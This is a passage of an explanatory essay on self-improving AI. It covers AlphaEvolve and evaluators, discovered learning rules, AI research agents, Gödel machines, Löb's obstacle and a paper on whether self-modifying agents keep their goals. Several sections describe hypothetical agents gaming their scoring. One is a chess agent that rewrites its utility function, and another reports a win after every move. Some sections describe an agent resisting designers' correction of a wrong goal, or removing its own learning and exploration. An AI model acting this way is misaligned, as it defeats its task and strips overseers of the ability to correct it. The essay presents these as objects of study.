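Eurisko was poor at judging its own new heuristics, so Lenat read its results and decided which ones to keep. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, instead uses a scoring program that a person writes in advance. It has found new algorithms, but only for problems where a program can score the answer.

### How AlphaEvolve works

Suppose a courier firm wants to fit each day's parcels into as few vans as possible. It writes a simple program that loads parcels in the order they arrive and starts a new van when one is full. It also writes an evaluator that runs the program on 500 past days and counts the vans. AlphaEvolve then works in a loop:

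1. The firm marks the part of the program that may change, here the code that picks the next parcel. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* calls this part the EVOLVE-BLOCK and describes the code around it as immutable.
2. AlphaEvolve writes a prompt that contains the problem and some of the better programs so far.
3. Language models propose edits. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the fast Gemini Flash model supplies a wide range of ideas and the stronger Gemini Pro supplies more considered ones. As *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes the format, an edit gives a passage to find and the text to replace it with.
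4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
5. AlphaEvolve stores the program and its score in a database, then returns to step 2. When the database is full, it deletes some programs, taking into account how different they are as well as how well they scored.

One edit might make the program load the largest parcels first, which usually means it needs fewer vans. Another might make it group parcels by shape and score slightly worse. Keeping the second program can still help, because a later edit might combine the two ideas.

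The check that no van is over capacity has to stay outside the part of the code marked for editing, or an edit could delete the check and let the program put every parcel in one van.

AlphaEvolve changes only the marked code, so its goal, improvement procedure and acceptance rule stay the same throughout a run. It works on a program separate from itself, unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that edits its own scaffold. *ThetaEvolve* lists manually designing an "unhackable evaluator" as the first step for any new task.

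### A new way to multiply matrices

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The usual way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 matrices, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report a method that takes 48 and also works for complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. They call it the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in this setting in 56 years.

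AlphaEvolve didn't write the 48 steps directly. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that it evolved a program that searches for such methods. The search program looks for numbers that satisfy

$$T = \sum_{r=1}^{R} u_r \otimes v_r \otimes w_r$$

T is a fixed table that records which products of entries belong in each entry of the answer. Each term on the right describes one multiplication. The list $u_r$ combines entries of the first matrix into one number, $v_r$ does the same for the second matrix, and $w_r$ determines where their product goes in the answer. R is the number of multiplications, so the aim is to satisfy the equation with the smallest possible R.

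The search program starts with rough guesses for these lists and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the difference between the two sides. AlphaEvolve rewrote much of this program, including how it chose its first guesses and how it measured the difference. One change steered the search toward simple values, which helps because the difference must be exactly zero. DeepMind counts 15 successive edits.

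This problem is well suited to an evaluator. For 4 × 4 matrices, T has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 entries. If both sides agree exactly on all of them, the method is correct for every pair of matrices, so there is no need to test it on examples. A nearly correct method also scores better than one that is far off, so the scores can guide the search.

The reduction in multiplications grows when a program applies the method repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can be divided into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, and each block divided the same way, for six levels in total. The new method therefore takes 48⁶ multiplications where Strassen's takes 49⁶, about 12% fewer. For n × n matrices, the number of multiplications grows roughly as $n^{2.792}$, compared with $n^{2.807}$ for Strassen's method.

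Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubted that this had much practical value. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), he pointed out that the method uses complex numbers even when both matrices contain only real ones, and that multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications. The true count for real matrices would then be between 50 and 144, depending on how many of the 48 steps involve complex numbers. He added that mathematicians already had methods whose operation count grows as about $n^{2.37}$, though these are too cumbersome to use. Davis wrote this less than three weeks after the announcement. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, however, counts the record of 48 as holding for real matrices too.

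DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in 20%. One improvement was on the "kissing number" problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. The proven upper limit is 868, so the true maximum could be much higher. Davis noted that DeepMind had published only the 13 problems with improved answers, and hadn't disclosed how much human time or how many attempts they took. Without that information, it is hard to say how well AlphaEvolve would do on a new problem.

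### Speeding up the model that proposes the edits

AlphaEvolve also improved code used to train Gemini, the family of models that proposes its edits. A lot of training time goes to multiplying matrices too large to handle in one piece. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide them, which made one such routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures suggest that the routine had taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. DeepMind reports that optimising a routine like this used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

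This is a limited form of self-improvement. The faster routine is tested against the old one's output, so it speeds up training without changing what Gemini learns. People at Google also had to adopt the routine and train the next model before AlphaEvolve could benefit.

AlphaEvolve's method for scheduling jobs in Google's data centres is closer to a new rule, because no existing program specifies the best way to assign jobs to computers. The method recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide and had been in use for more than a year when DeepMind announced it. AlphaEvolve wrote it as ordinary code, so engineers can read and correct it.

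Davis was impressed by these practical results but saw "zero evidence" that AlphaEvolve would be useful in science outside mathematics. DeepMind has since reported several such uses. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a 30% reduction in one kind of error in reading DNA, and quotes a director at the sequencing company PacBio confirming that accuracy improved. In a problem about running electricity grids, the rate at which a neural network found workable solutions rose from 14% to more than 88%. AlphaEvolve also suggested quantum computer circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones.

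DeepMind selected these successes, so they don't show how often AlphaEvolve fails. They do weaken Davis's claim about science. In each case there was something to measure, such as the error rate. The mathematician Terence Tao describes a similar use, in which he and others use such tools to look for counterexamples before trying to prove a statement. Google has sold AlphaEvolve as a generally available product since July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's announcement (2025).

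### Discovering rules for learning

The same approach might find a better way for AI systems to learn. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives rewards, such as points in a video game. An update rule then determines how the agent's neural network changes. Researchers normally write this rule as equations, after a lot of trial and error.

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, describe a rule that DeepMind discovered by machine and published in *Nature*. The rule is itself a neural network, called the meta-network. It takes an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change. The discovery process has two levels:

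1. Many agents each play in their own environment, and all of them learn using the same meta-network. It starts with random numbers, so at first its advice is useless.
2. The system estimates how well the agents are doing and calculates how to adjust the meta-network so that agents using it would learn better. It makes the adjustment and repeats the process.

Oh and colleagues discovered the first version, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. They then used it, unchanged, to train agents on two sets of environments not used to discover it. They discovered a second version, Disco103, using all three sets, and tested both versions on further games, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The discovered rules matched or beat the best existing ones on several benchmarks, and improved as the researchers added environments.

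The researchers also let agents make some predictions without specifying what to predict, and the meta-network came to use these for events in the near future, such as a large reward. That makes this a better example of a new rule than a faster matrix routine. The evaluation still came from the games' scores. People wrote the process that adjusted the meta-network, and an agent that trains with the finished rule can't change that rule. The rule is also harder to read than AlphaEvolve's code because it is a network of numbers.

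*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) uses a loop more like AlphaEvolve's to design neural networks, choose training data and develop learning algorithms. After each experiment, a language model reads the full results and writes a short report, which the system can use in later rounds.

For network design, Xu and colleagues started from DeltaNet, a human-designed alternative to standard attention. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each word to the others. If a text becomes ten times longer, standard attention needs about 100 times as much computation, while DeltaNet needs about ten times as much. ASI-Evolve produced 1,350 candidates in 1,773 rounds, and 105 of them outperformed DeltaNet. The best scored 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet, nearly three times the gain from recent human designs.

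The best of the learning algorithms beat GRPO, a widely used method, by up to 12.5 points on one mathematics contest and 11.67 on another, AIME 2024. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 11.67 points is about three or four more correct answers.

For the network design task, the researchers gave ASI-Evolve about 150 notes drawn from 100 papers on related designs. They report that notes like these helped it improve faster at the start. Xu Weixian, the lead researcher, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the team had supplied "a large amount of human prior experience" and that people always proposed the purpose and core ideas, as quoted in New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking*. People also specified how to score each experiment.

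The company doubleAI claims to have gone further. Its November 2026 blog post, *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?*, describes an agent that alters a neural network during training. The agent looks for things the network is failing to learn. It can then change the data, the training objective, the update rule or the network's design, sometimes by inserting a small program as a new layer.

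In one experiment, a network learned standard algorithms on inputs of certain sizes but failed on sizes in between. For example, such a network might sort lists of 8 and 16 items but not 12. According to doubleAI, the added programs raised accuracy on the in-between sizes from 33% to 79%. The company also had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash act as the agent on itself, and reports that the model's accuracy on two 2026 mathematics contests rose from 64% to 71%.

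These are doubleAI's own figures for what it calls early results. If they are accurate, the agent changed parts of training that people usually fix in advance, including the objective. But the contests had known answers, and the company expects people to keep setting "the goal and the rules".

### Why a new rule is harder to find

AlphaEvolve needs an evaluator before it can start searching. In the repair example from earlier sections, it could write thousands of rules for deciding which repairs in a block of flats matter most, but the landlord would need a program to score them. For each rule, that program might replay last year's requests with two repair workers and add up the cost of any damage that occurred while tenants waited.

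The winning rule would probably put leaks first. It might also leave a broken lift for weeks, even if a tenant in a wheelchair can't get out, because that doesn't damage the building. The landlord would then have to add a cost for each day without a lift and run the search again. The search exposed a gap in the landlord's definition of importance, but it can't determine how many pounds a day without a lift should count for.

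Experts who use AlphaEvolve face the same problem. DeepMind set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding scores that led to valid solutions. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve on a problem in geometry, concludes that correctness is "inseparable from the specification of the scoring function".

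Even a well-chosen score can mislead if the test is too short. If the landlord replays only July, a rule that never gets the gutters cleared may score best, since the flooding comes in winter. Replaying a whole year would reveal the problem but take 12 times as long for each candidate. AI researchers face the same trade-off with much longer tests. Xu and colleagues estimate that fully testing one network design takes tens to hundreds of hours on a graphics processor, so their system can use quick tests to reject flawed candidates. A quick test could also reject a design that learns slowly at first but ends up better.

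Short tests are also noisier, and searching through many candidates makes this worse. If 1,000 rules are equally good but chance affects their scores, the one with the highest score will look like an improvement. Retesting that rule on new data would usually remove its apparent lead.

The number of possible programs is a further obstacle. Suppose a program involves 10 independent choices, such as which request to look at first and how to break ties, and each choice has 5 options. The number of different programs is

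$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$$

or about 9.8 million. With 20 choices it is

$$5^{20} = 95{,}367{,}431{,}640{,}625$$

or about 95 trillion. At one test per second, trying every program would take 113 days in the first case and about 3 million years in the second. Doubling the number of choices squares the number of programs.

Choices usually interact, so the landlord can't reliably find the best program by testing each choice separately. Putting leaks first might help only if the rule also sends a plumber, so either change would look useless if tested alone. If the choices didn't interact, the landlord could test the 5 options for each choice in turn and find the best program in 100 tests.

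A search can therefore test only a tiny fraction of the possible programs. Davis notes that AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, tried millions of programs for a problem, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, an improvement he calls remarkable. Even 10,000 tests would cover only about one in 10 billion of the programs with 20 choices. The search can still work because the language model proposes edits that resemble code people have found useful, and the scores show which edits to build on. Both help less with a new rule, because the model has less similar code to learn from and the score may be wrong.

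### Research without an evaluator

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research that had no automatic score. They asked the agents to answer the main questions from two papers that weren't yet public. One paper was about controlling the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works on tables of data receives unexpected input. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors. An author of each original paper then reviewed the result as if for a leading AI conference.

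The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, fixed faults in rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers repaired a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the experiment, 9 of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

Both papers failed anyway, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to those the original authors started with, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried several ways to detect unusual data, failed, and argued that no such detector could exist, which the paper's reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

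The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents needed to redesign the experiments or start again, but they mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold. That agent found more realistic data but made many of the same mistakes. It also spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas, which left little for testing the best one properly.

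Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work. They might also have preferred their own approach. Some of the researchers acknowledge that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and the team released the reviews so others could check its interpretation. The researchers couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, whose abilities in advanced AI research the company had deliberately limited. The results are good evidence about the models and scaffolds tested, but newer ones might do better.

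### What people still have to do

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, thinks solutions to all the remaining obstacles to self-improving AI already exist and only need refining. Interviewed for *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), he compared the field to image generation a decade ago, which produced poor pictures at first but convincing ones within a few years. He puts the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. Clune also has a financial interest in the idea, having co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that has raised more than $650 million to build such an AI.

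Zitong Yang, who completed a doctorate on self-improving AI at Stanford in 2026 and was about to join OpenAI when Schlak interviewed him, is less sure. He argues that people still choose which part of the code an AI should improve, and that "the real gap" is verification, because AI isn't good enough at judging its own results. A system that can't tell whether its latest change was good may get stuck after the first round.

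Clune and Yang could both be right, because Clune is forecasting and Yang is describing present systems. AlphaEvolve and the discovered learning rules support Clune's view that machines can find methods people have missed. But people chose the problems and supplied the scores, as Yang would expect. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had more freedom, and they had trouble deciding which ideas were worth testing properly.

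Better AI reviewers could narrow Yang's gap. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable judge of research could drive rapid progress, because developers could train models to satisfy it. In their main experiments, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. A fairer test would include good papers to see whether the reviewer accepted them.

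## The Gödel machine, which would change itself only after a proof

AlphaEvolve keeps a program if it scores well on a test that people have written. In *Gödel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a program that would change itself only after proving that the change was worth making. It could rewrite all of its own software this way, including the code that searches for proofs and the definition of its goal. Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, named the machine after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 published formulas that refer to themselves. The paper, which he last revised in December 2006, contains a design and several theorems but no experiments.

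### The parts of the machine

The software has two parts, which share the processor's time. The problem solver deals with the outside world and could be any ordinary learning program. The proof searcher looks for useful changes to the software, including changes to itself.

Every proof starts from axioms, statements that the machine accepts without proof. A Gödel machine's axioms describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the contents of memory
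- the software as it stands when the machine starts
- the environment, meaning whatever people know about how the outside world responds
- the reward that each input brings and the cost of each instruction
- the goal, written as a utility function, which gives every situation a number
- ordinary mathematics, including probability.

A program can contain a complete description of itself, though this may seem circular. Programmers can write a program that prints its own source code, and Schmidhuber relies on the same possibility.

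A typical utility function is

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\,\sum_{\tau=\text{time}}^{T} r(\tau)\ \middle|\ s, Env\right]$$

Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of the environment, r(τ) is the reward at time τ, and T is the end of the machine's life. E_μ is the average over possible futures, weighted by how likely they are. The whole expression is the total reward the machine can expect from now on. It accounts for the time spent searching for proofs, which the machine could otherwise spend earning rewards.

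The proof searcher tests "proof techniques", which are programs that produce proofs. A technique can add a line to a proof only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, or recording something it has read from the machine's memory. This prevents it from writing an invalid proof.

The searcher gives shorter techniques more time. It works in phases, and in phase i it runs a technique w for up to $2^i P(w)$ steps, where P(w) is a probability that shrinks as the technique gets longer. If the probability halves with each extra instruction, a technique of three instructions gets 128 steps in phase 10, and one of ten instructions gets one step.

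### What it has to prove

While a technique builds a proof, it also writes a program that would carry out the proposed rewrite. The machine runs that program only if the proof ends in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{switchbit}(t_1)=1),\, Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{switchbit}(t_1)=0),\, Env(t_1)]$$

The switchbit is a single bit in memory. If it is 1, the machine carries out the rewrite, and if it is 0, the machine keeps searching. The symbol ⊕ means "the same state, but with the bit set to this value". The theorem states that rewriting at time $t_1$ has a higher expected utility than continuing to search. Checking a proof takes time, so $t_1$ is slightly in the future. If $t_1$ has passed when the check ends, the machine doesn't carry out the rewrite.

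Suppose a machine has 100 hours left and earns 10 points an hour. It has found a change that would raise this to 12. Its searcher is also going to find a better change in five hours' time, which will raise earnings to 20 points an hour. If the machine waits for the better change, it will earn

$$5 \times 10 + 95 \times 20 = 1{,}950$$

If the machine makes the small change now and the searcher keeps working, it will earn 5 × 12 + 95 × 20 = 1,960, so the change is worth making. But if the small change deletes the searcher, the machine will earn only 100 × 12 = 1,200. Both versions of the change immediately raise earnings by two points an hour, but only the version that keeps the searcher can satisfy the target theorem.

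The right-hand side of the target theorem includes the value of everything the searcher might find later, so a proof that switching is better also proves that waiting for another rewrite is worse. This is why Schmidhuber calls an accepted rewrite "globally optimal". A simpler method that accepts any immediate improvement can end up with a program that no small change improves, even though a much better program exists. The proof also has to account for how the rewrite affects later rewrites, so Schmidhuber doesn't need a separate program to supervise the proof searcher, or another to supervise that one.

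The result is "global" only in a limited sense, because it depends on the utility function, axioms and proof searcher the machine starts with, and it doesn't establish that the new program is the best one possible. Schmidhuber also describes a looser version that replaces > with ≥, so the machine can make any change that is provably no worse than not making it.

### Which parts it could rewrite

Schmidhuber gives examples of rewrites to almost every part of the software:

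| Part | Possible rewrite |
|---|---|
| Problem solver | Carry out experiments to learn about the environment |
| Proof searcher | Speed up a subroutine, try proofs in another order, or stop searching |
| Axioms | Add or substitute theorems that follow from the original axioms |
| Utility function and target theorem | Adopt new versions that are provably better by the old ones |

The machine can change its goal, its improvement procedure and its acceptance rule. It might delete its proof searcher if, for example, its best option is to press the same lever as fast as possible forever. Schmidhuber's short retrospective on AI, *2006* (2007), repeats that a rewrite can be globally optimal even if it destroys the searcher.

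The machine can't rewrite the parts of memory that hold the clock and the inputs, because the hardware reserves them, so it can't simply give itself a better input. It could still improve its hardware by acting on the outside world. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a life of 100 years that spends ten of them building a faster computer.

Each change to a core rule has to satisfy the current rules. Schmidhuber argues that the machine couldn't adopt a bogus utility function that gives huge rewards for nothing, because it would first have to prove that the switch was useful according to its present utility function. In Eurisko, by contrast, the heuristic H59 gained a high score by adding its name to other heuristics' discoveries. Before accepting a rewrite with such a score, a Gödel machine would have to prove that the rewrite would bring more real reward.

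### Useful changes without a proof

Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Some improvements to a Gödel machine may therefore be real but impossible to prove, and the machine has to ignore them. It also has to ignore improvements whose proofs need more time or memory than it has.

Schmidhuber wasn't worried by this, because he thought humans "cannot do much either" without a proof. But people often adopt a useful change without one. Google uses AlphaEvolve's scheduling method because it recovers computing capacity in practice. Proving that it will do so next year would require an axiom about which jobs will arrive, and a more powerful theorem prover wouldn't supply that axiom. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with measured results.

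Changes inside the computer are easier to prove useful. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. The machine might be able to prove that the rewrite is worth the short time it takes, without calculating the exact utility of making it or not making it. The compiler proofs described earlier were easier in one respect, because they didn't have to show that a change was worth making.

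Finding the proof could also take too long. Schmidhuber's search method is optimal only up to a constant factor of 1/P(w), where P(w) is the probability initially assigned to the proof technique that succeeds. If that technique is 20 instructions long, and each instruction is chosen from 64 equally likely ones, the factor is 64²⁰, or about 10³⁶. The machine could speed up its searcher, but it would have to find the first improvement with the original, slow searcher. Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which useful theorems people should supply as extra axioms so that the machine doesn't have to prove them from scratch.

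### Axioms that are wrong about the world

A proof is only as reliable as its axioms. Suppose one of the axioms states that the power supply never fails. The machine might then prove that it should delete its backups to free up memory. The proof would be valid, but the machine could lose everything in the next power cut.

An axiom that contradicts what the machine observes can be even worse. Suppose an axiom states that a temperature sensor never reads above 100, and one day it reads 101. The machine can record the reading as a theorem, so its proofs can use both the axiom and the reading. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the machine could prove the target theorem for any rewrite, including one that erases its software. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem explicitly assumes that the axioms are consistent.

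He suggests using probabilities to avoid some of these problems. If the axiom gives a 99.9% probability that the sensor stays at or below 100, a reading of 101 is surprising but doesn't contradict it. He also points out that physical hardware makes errors, so a realistic machine should treat even its own theorems as only probably true. The people who write the axioms still have to choose reasonable probabilities.

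The machine's axioms also can't describe everything. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, survey the problems that arise because an agent is part of the world it reasons about. Traditional theories let the agent model its environment in every detail, as if from outside. A real agent's model has to fit inside the world, so it must leave things out. An engineer can state exactly how a processor carries out an instruction, but has no comparable rules for the customers, competitors and weather that may determine whether a rewrite helps.

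### Löb's theorem

Even if every axiom were true, a machine that acts only on statements it can prove would face another obstacle. It would be useful for the machine to prove that whatever it proves is true, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that it can't do this in general.

Let S be a set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic, and let □P mean "S can prove P". In words, if S can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", S can also prove P itself. In symbols,

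$$\text{if } S \vdash \Box P \rightarrow P, \quad\text{then } S \vdash P$$

where ⊢ means "proves". It might seem that S should be able to prove □P → P for every P, since this states only that its proofs are reliable. Löb's theorem rules this out for any consistent S. If P is "0 = 1", for example, then proving □P → P would let S prove that 0 = 1.

The proof uses a sentence L that is about its own provability:

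1. Assume that S proves □P → P.
2. Gödel's method gives a sentence L that S can prove equivalent to □L → P.
3. If S proves L, then it also proves □L → P, by step 2. It can also prove □L, because it can check its own proof of L. It therefore proves P. S can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P.
4. Steps 1 and 3 together give □L → P.
5. By step 2, this is equivalent to L, so S has proved L.
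6. S can therefore prove □L, and with step 4 it proves P.

### Approving an equally strong successor

This matters when an agent builds another agent that reasons as well as it does. Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and opens a valve only after proving in S that doing so is safe. It designs a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses S. Before handing over the plant, it tries to prove that every valve setting the successor chooses will be safe.

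The agent knows that the successor will choose a setting v only if S can prove that v is safe. To conclude that v really is safe, it needs

$$\Box\,\text{Safe}(v) \rightarrow \text{Safe}(v)$$

for every setting v that the successor might choose. By Löb's theorem, S can prove this only for settings it can already prove safe. If it could prove the statement for all settings, it could prove that all settings were safe, including the dangerous ones. The agent could check some settings one at a time, but it wants a successor so that it doesn't have to work out every case in advance. It ends up acting on its own proofs while being unable to approve a machine that would do exactly the same.

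Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this problem in a 2013 paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky called the problem the Löbian obstacle in his announcement of the paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. "Tiling" agents approve successors very similar to themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

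A Gödel machine could meet the same obstacle when a rewritten version would act on new proofs of its own. Some changes, such as a rewrite that only speeds up the search, may avoid it. The old and new versions would then act on the same proofs, so the machine might be able to compare the two versions without proving that those proofs are trustworthy.

An agent could avoid the obstacle if each successor used a weaker system than its predecessor. Suppose S₃ contains everything in S₂, plus an axiom stating that S₂'s proofs are reliable, and S₂ is built from S₁ and S₁ from S₀ in the same way. An agent that uses S₃ can approve a successor that uses S₂, but after three generations the agent uses S₀ and can't approve a successor. Alternatively, the agent could keep the original proof checker and require it to check every action the successor suggests. The agent then doesn't need to trust the successor,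 but the checker can never change.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways for agents that reason by logic to avoid the obstacle. They extended their method to environments that are partly unknown but not random, and gave a version for probabilities that they called "very crude". A full version is harder because new facts can lower a probability but can't invalidate a logical proof. An agent might be 99% sure that a valve is safe, then hear a rattle and lower its estimate to 60%.

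Reasoning with probabilities may also help. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason this way, though he didn't show that such agents would tile. The paper sketches some basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. It covers several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it received its evidence. These results concern idealised agents and are a long way from working software.

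### Why ask for a proof at all?

Yudkowsky wanted something like a proof because small risks add up when a system changes itself many times. If each change has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through 100 changes safely is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Proofs from true axioms don't add a new risk at each step. He thought statistical tests were unsuitable for changes that could ruin the system, such as changes to the code that interprets its goal.

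Some readers of his post doubted the work was relevant. One argued that AI could be designed in so many ways that research on any single model of self-modification was very unlikely to matter. Yudkowsky agreed that the paper was far from how a realistic AI would work. He compared it to describing a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power, which is a long way from building a real chess computer but shows that you understand the problem.

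The reader's doubt looks stronger now, because coding agents that edit themselves usually accept changes based on test results, and Löb's theorem doesn't block an agent that doesn't require a proof. But Yudkowsky's arithmetic still applies, because each change accepted after an imperfect test adds another chance of a serious mistake.

### Would such an agent change its goal?

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently intelligent system able to rewrite its utility function would protect its goal rather than swap it for an easier one, because the goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions also pursue it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues stated this argument mathematically and looked for cases where it fails.

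In their model, an agent's action can change the outside world and also choose the agent's next policy (its rule for choosing actions) or its next utility function. They compare three kinds of agent by how each one calculates the value of an action:

$$\text{Realistic:}\quad E[\,u_t + \gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}\,]$$

$$\text{Ignorant:}\quad E[\,u_t + \gamma V_t^{\pi}\,]$$

$$\text{Hedonistic:}\quad E[\,u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}\,]$$

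The agent's present utility function is $u_t$, and $u_{t+1}$ is its utility function after the action. V is the value of everything that happens later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent's present policy is π, and $\pi_{t+1}$ is its policy after it changes itself. A realistic agent predicts how a change will affect its behaviour and judges the results by its present goal. An ignorant agent also uses its present goal but assumes that its behaviour will stay the same. A hedonistic agent judges the future by the goal it will have then.

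Suppose an agent has goal A. If it keeps A, it will produce 10 units of A. If it adopts goal B, it will produce 100 units of B and none of A.

| Agent | Value of keeping A | Value of adopting B | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 10 | 0 | Keeps A |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | Could do either |
| Hedonistic | 10 | 100 | Adopts B |

The realistic agent has no reason to switch goals for the 100 units of B, because B has no value under its present goal. The ignorant agent expects to keep producing 10 units of A whichever goal it has, so it might switch by accident and then produce no A. The hedonistic agent treats 100 units of B as better than 10 units of A, although it cares about B only after the switch.

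Everitt and colleagues illustrate hedonistic behaviour with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. It finds a bug that lets it change its own utility function by typing a command, and it makes the function always return 1, the highest possible value. It then has no reason to win. In the worst case, it would care only about surviving and stopping anyone from changing its utility function back. A realistic agent that found the same bug would leave its utility function alone, because its future self would otherwise play worse chess.

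For realistic agents, they proved that if the first policy is optimal, every policy the agent actually changes to will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. Such an agent might still rewrite its code to run faster. Its designers don't need to add a penalty for self-modification, which might have discouraged useful changes as well as harmful ones. A Gödel machine likewise judges a new utility function by its present one.

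### When the argument fails

The hedonistic and ignorant agents show that intelligence alone doesn't protect a goal. The agent also has to predict the effects of changing itself and judge them by its present goal. The proof assumes that the agent knows exactly what each self-modification will do, but a real agent might damage its goal by mistake while trying to speed up its code.

The agent's surroundings can also give it a reason to change its goal. Suppose someone who can read its code promises to produce 30 units of A if it adopts B. Adopting B is worth 30 by the agent's present goal, while keeping A is worth 10, so even a realistic agent would switch. Everitt and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the environment doesn't respond to changes inside the agent. They also leave out cases where someone else changes the agent's goal.

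An agent can also defeat the purpose of its goal without changing the goal. If the chess agent's goal is to receive reports that it has won, it might alter the chess program to report a win after every move. The agent's utility function would stay the same, so the theorem doesn't rule this out.

The argument is least informative about systems with no explicit goal. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent uses a utility function to compare possible futures, but a language model's weights don't contain a separate formula of this kind. If the model never compares its present goal with a proposed one, the theorem gives no reason to expect it to keep its goal or to change it, so researchers would have to test how it behaves.

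One can always invent a utility function that fits a system's behaviour. Everitt and colleagues note that, when an agent can't modify itself, any policy is optimal under a utility function that gives the highest value to following it. But such a function predicts nothing new. If a system pursued A on Monday and B on Tuesday, someone could say that its goal had always been "A on Monday and B on Tuesday".

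Even when the argument holds, the designers may not want the result. Suppose they wanted B but wrote A by mistake. A realistic agent will resist the correction, since it would reduce the agent's success from 10 to 0 as measured by its present goal. If the designers planned for its utility function to change as it learned what people want, it may modify itself to stop learning. If they made it occasionally try random actions to discover something new, it may remove that feature too, because random actions usually lower the utility it expects.

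## The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that edits its own program

A new tool might help a coding agent or confuse the model that uses it. Nobody can prove in advance which will happen, so a Gödel machine would have to leave the tool out. The Darwin Gödel Machine adds the tool, tries the new version on programming tasks and records how many it solves. Zhang, Hu and colleagues, including Jeff Clune, whose forecast about self-improving AI appeared earlier, described the system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* in May 2025. They presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. The name refers to Darwin because the system keeps a growing collection of agents and makes new ones by changing old ones.

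### One round, step by step

The system starts with a deliberately simple coding agent, which is Python code around a frozen model. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The second tool can only edit a file by replacing all of it, so to fix one line in a 2,000-line file, the model has to write out all 2,000 lines again.

A round on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software faults described earlier, goes like this:

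1. Choose a parent. The system picks an agent from its archive at random, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. Diagnose a failure. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, then describes one improvement.
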